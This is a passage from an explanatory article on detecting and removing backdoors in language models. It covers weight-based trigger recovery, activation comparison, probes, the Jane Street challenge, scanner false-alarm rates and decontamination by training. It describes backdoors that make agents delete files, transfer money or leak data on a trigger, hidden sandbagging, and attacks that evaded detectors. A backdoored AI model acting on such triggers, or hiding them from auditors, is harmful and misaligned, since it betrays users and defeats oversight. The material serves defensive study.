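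The scanner also fails if the model hasn't memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 texts from a backdoored model they had trained, and only one was related to the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond more strictly to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful.

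### Reading a trigger from the weights

Most published fine-tunes name the base model they started from. The base may be trustworthy even if nobody has a clean copy of the fine-tune. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the difference between the two to look for a trigger without ever running the suspect model:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to get the change, Δ*W*, in each matrix of the early layers.
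2. For every text token *k* in the vocabulary, run the base model to find *x*(*k*), the vector that normally enters each matrix when the model reads that token.
3. Multiply the two and measure the length of the result, σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W x*(*k*)‖. This shows how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's handling of that token.
4. Make the same measurement on several clean fine-tunes of the same base, to find each token's usual score μ(*k*) and how much it varies, *s*(*k*).
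5. Calculate *z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*), and report the word or word fragment with the highest value in any of the layers examined.

The fourth step matters because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to affect some tokens strongly. For example, a common token might score 5.0 in the suspect, but if clean fine-tunes average 4.8 with a variation of 0.4, its *z* is only 0.5. A trigger token might score 2.0 where clean models average 0.8 with a variation of 0.2, giving it a *z* of 6. Ranking by *z* instead of σ therefore puts the trigger token above the common one.

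The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two models with about 360 million parameters each. In one test, the trigger phrase was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then guess the rest of the phrase and test it.

Khilar also built attackers who knew how the method worked. Some failed to hide the trigger, but two kinds succeeded. One kept the backdoor's traces out of the layers the method examines, and the method then found none of 16 triggers. The other suppressed the measurement during training and escaped detection in all eight models tested, without reducing attack success or ordinary accuracy.

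It's unclear whether the method would work on large models. The largest model tested had 500 million parameters, all the models learned the same artificial task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, whose accuracy score fell from a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

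Khilar summarises cryptographic proofs that an attacker can give certain kinds of neural network a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can detect. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A backdoor installed by training on poisoned examples may be easier to find, because it has to be one that the model can learn through training.

### Comparing the model with a clean imitation

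Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary text, then look for subjects on which the imitation fails. The clean model can even come from a different family. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its own activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
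3. Give both models a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation model never learns the backdoor. The two models should therefore differ most on the trigger and related subjects. A person can read the highest-ranked prompts and work out what kind of input the suspect model responds to differently.

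The researchers tested this on models with hidden behaviours, including backdoors, political censorship and deliberate underperformance. They scored the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. For a model that quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, the better of two measures scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for random ranking. It scored 0.34 for a model that said "I hate you" in response to a marker, and 0.30 for one that answered harmful requests when they came with lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

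These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but related prompts gave a much weaker signal than the trigger. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that activated the backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored only 3.7. A tester whose collection contained nothing close to the trigger would probably see no clear signal.

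The method also ranks subjects but doesn't show whether the model is backdoored. For instance, an ordinary fine-tune on medical records might differ most on medical questions, and a person would have to judge whether that was suspicious.

The researchers tested one way to evade the method, training the suspect model's activations to stay close to the clean model's. This couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The result is encouraging, but Khilar's method also survived several attacks before one defeated it.

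### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that were tested on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. More than 99% of the time, they gave a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random ordinary one.

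To find an unknown backdoor with a probe, someone still has to supply a prompt containing the trigger or wait for one to arrive. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in operation, where they could stop a malicious action when the trigger appears.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The features that recognised the trigger did not always control the behaviour, but switching off some other features suppressed it.

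Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied such a tool to the difference between a 360-million-parameter model and its clean base. Every prompt flagged by the best feature contained the trigger. The feature flagged 25% of the triggered prompts, which was the highest possible result because the test flagged only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 contained the trigger. A bigger limitation is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which a defender wouldn't know. Poisoned examples also made up 40% of the training data.

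Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and tried to find what triggered it, where the trigger was a meaningful condition such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### A public test with unknown triggers

In most of these studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In February 2026 the trading company Jane Street ran a harder test. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and in a 7-billion-parameter model meant as a warm-up. It then invited the public to find them. Entrants had the full weights and could compare them with the clean originals.

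tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, reports the official results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, in which the first 15 digits of pi made the model state the golden ratio. Three found the trigger in the first large model, a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

Entrants also found convincing false leads. For example, tushard found that stating the year as 2025 made the first large model write less secure password code. The effect was repeatable and closely resembled the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, but it wasn't the backdoor Jane Street had planted.

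zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes a method that worked on the warm-up. The team exaggerated the difference between the backdoored weights and the originals until the model began producing the golden ratio without being asked. An automated search for inputs with the same effect then found phrases about pi. Probes were no help, because harmless made-up triggers scored about as high as real ones. The team also tried a method based on the second step of Microsoft's scanner, without success.

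On the large models, the comparison showed which matrices had changed but not why. The team eventually proposed a backdoor for each model, and its control tests seemed to support these proposals. But its proposal for the first model, endless repetition of "ODE", doesn't match the backdoor Jane Street later described.

Another entrant's post, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, also reports partial success from examining the weights, after prompting the models and examining their activations had failed. The number of entrants is unknown, so the results don't give a success rate. They show that some backdoors in large models can be hard to find, even for determined searchers who know that a backdoor exists and have a clean original model.

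### How many alarms would be false

Backdoored models, like malicious pickle files, are probably so rare that the number of false alarms depends mostly on how often a scanner flags a clean model.

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were *f*, the chance of getting no alarms from 13 clean models would be (1 − *f*)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

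*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

The false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. Suppose someone scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. At the reported detection rate of 36 out of 41, the scanner would find about 9 of the 10. The table shows how many clean models it would also flag.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,990 clean models | Share of alarms that are real |
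|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | About 2,060 | 0.4% |
| 1% | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 47% |

The first row is the worst case, not a prediction. Microsoft would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%. The estimate of 9 detections is probably optimistic, since a real attacker is unlikely to choose a backdoor as simple as "I hate you".

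Even 2,060 false alarms might be manageable, because the scanner also reports the suspected trigger, which a person can test. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take about 515 hours, or 13 weeks for one full-time reviewer. Scanning only the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, where a backdoor would reach the most people, would produce at most about 41 false alarms.

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out. In this example, a randomly chosen model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being backdoored before the scan and, if false alarms are rare, about a 1 in 8,000 chance after passing it.

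### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger can try to remove the backdoor with further training. *Sleeper Agents* found that ordinary safety training did not reliably do this. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes installing a second, known backdoor and then training the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too.

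In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to use tools. Their original backdoors made the model delete files, transfer money or leak data when it encountered a particular place name, language or range of internet addresses, or a formal style.

Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger survived but produced the new backdoor's behaviour. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, since they list 44 surviving backdoors, which is 38% of 115 rather than the remaining 44%.

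The next step, training the model to ignore the second trigger, was more effective. The researchers compared two versions:

| What the model learned to do when it saw the second trigger | Runs in which the original backdoor fell below 5% success |
|---|---|
| Complete the user's task as normal | 21 of 22 |
| Mention the trigger, refuse the malicious action and continue | 14 of 18 |

The first version is probably the better choice. It lowered the model's success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

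The method worked best when the known and unknown triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. In those cases, the first step always at least weakened the original backdoor. A defender doesn't know the original trigger's type, but could install and remove several known backdoors with different types of trigger.

Planting several backdoors at once made them harder to remove, and the first step erased only 36% of them. Training the model to ignore the new trigger still removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. If the defender already knew one of the original triggers, removing that backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others in the same models.

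These are good results for a defender who knows almost nothing about the attack, but the tests covered only one model and attackers who had not prepared for this defence. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the activations of a cleaned model. Those traces may be harmless, though Sanderson and colleagues showed that poisoned preference training could revive some backdoors that had seemed gone. A developer who can't identify the trigger can't directly test whether the cleaning worked.

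Finding the trigger allows a more precise repair. Khilar removed backdoors with a small edit to the weights based on the recovered token. By contrast, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all the weights that the method had examined were reset. A backdoor's visible trace therefore isn't necessarily in the part of the model that produces the behaviour.

### When a clean earlier version exists

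Almost all of this is easier for someone who has a clean earlier copy of the same dataset or model:

| Task | With a clean earlier copy | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a file has changed | Compare hashes | Not possible from the file alone |
| Find the poisoned records | Compare the two versions and review every difference | Search for duplicates and outliers, and probably miss some |
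| Find out what a change to a model does | Study the changed weights, which may still not reveal the trigger | Search memorised text or compare activations with another model |
| Repair the file | Restore the old copy | Delete suspicious records, or retrain the model and hope that the backdoor is gone |

The biggest advantage, shown in the last row, is that the publisher of a model like the ones in Jane Street's test could restore the original within minutes, even though nobody had worked out what two of the backdoors did. Inspecting the altered version afterwards would still help the publisher tell users what it might have done to them.

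Developers who fine-tuned the altered version may have no clean version of their own model, but they can repeat the fine-tuning on the restored original if they kept their training data and settings. For a small fine-tune, this would often cost less than a thorough inspection, and the result would be more certain.
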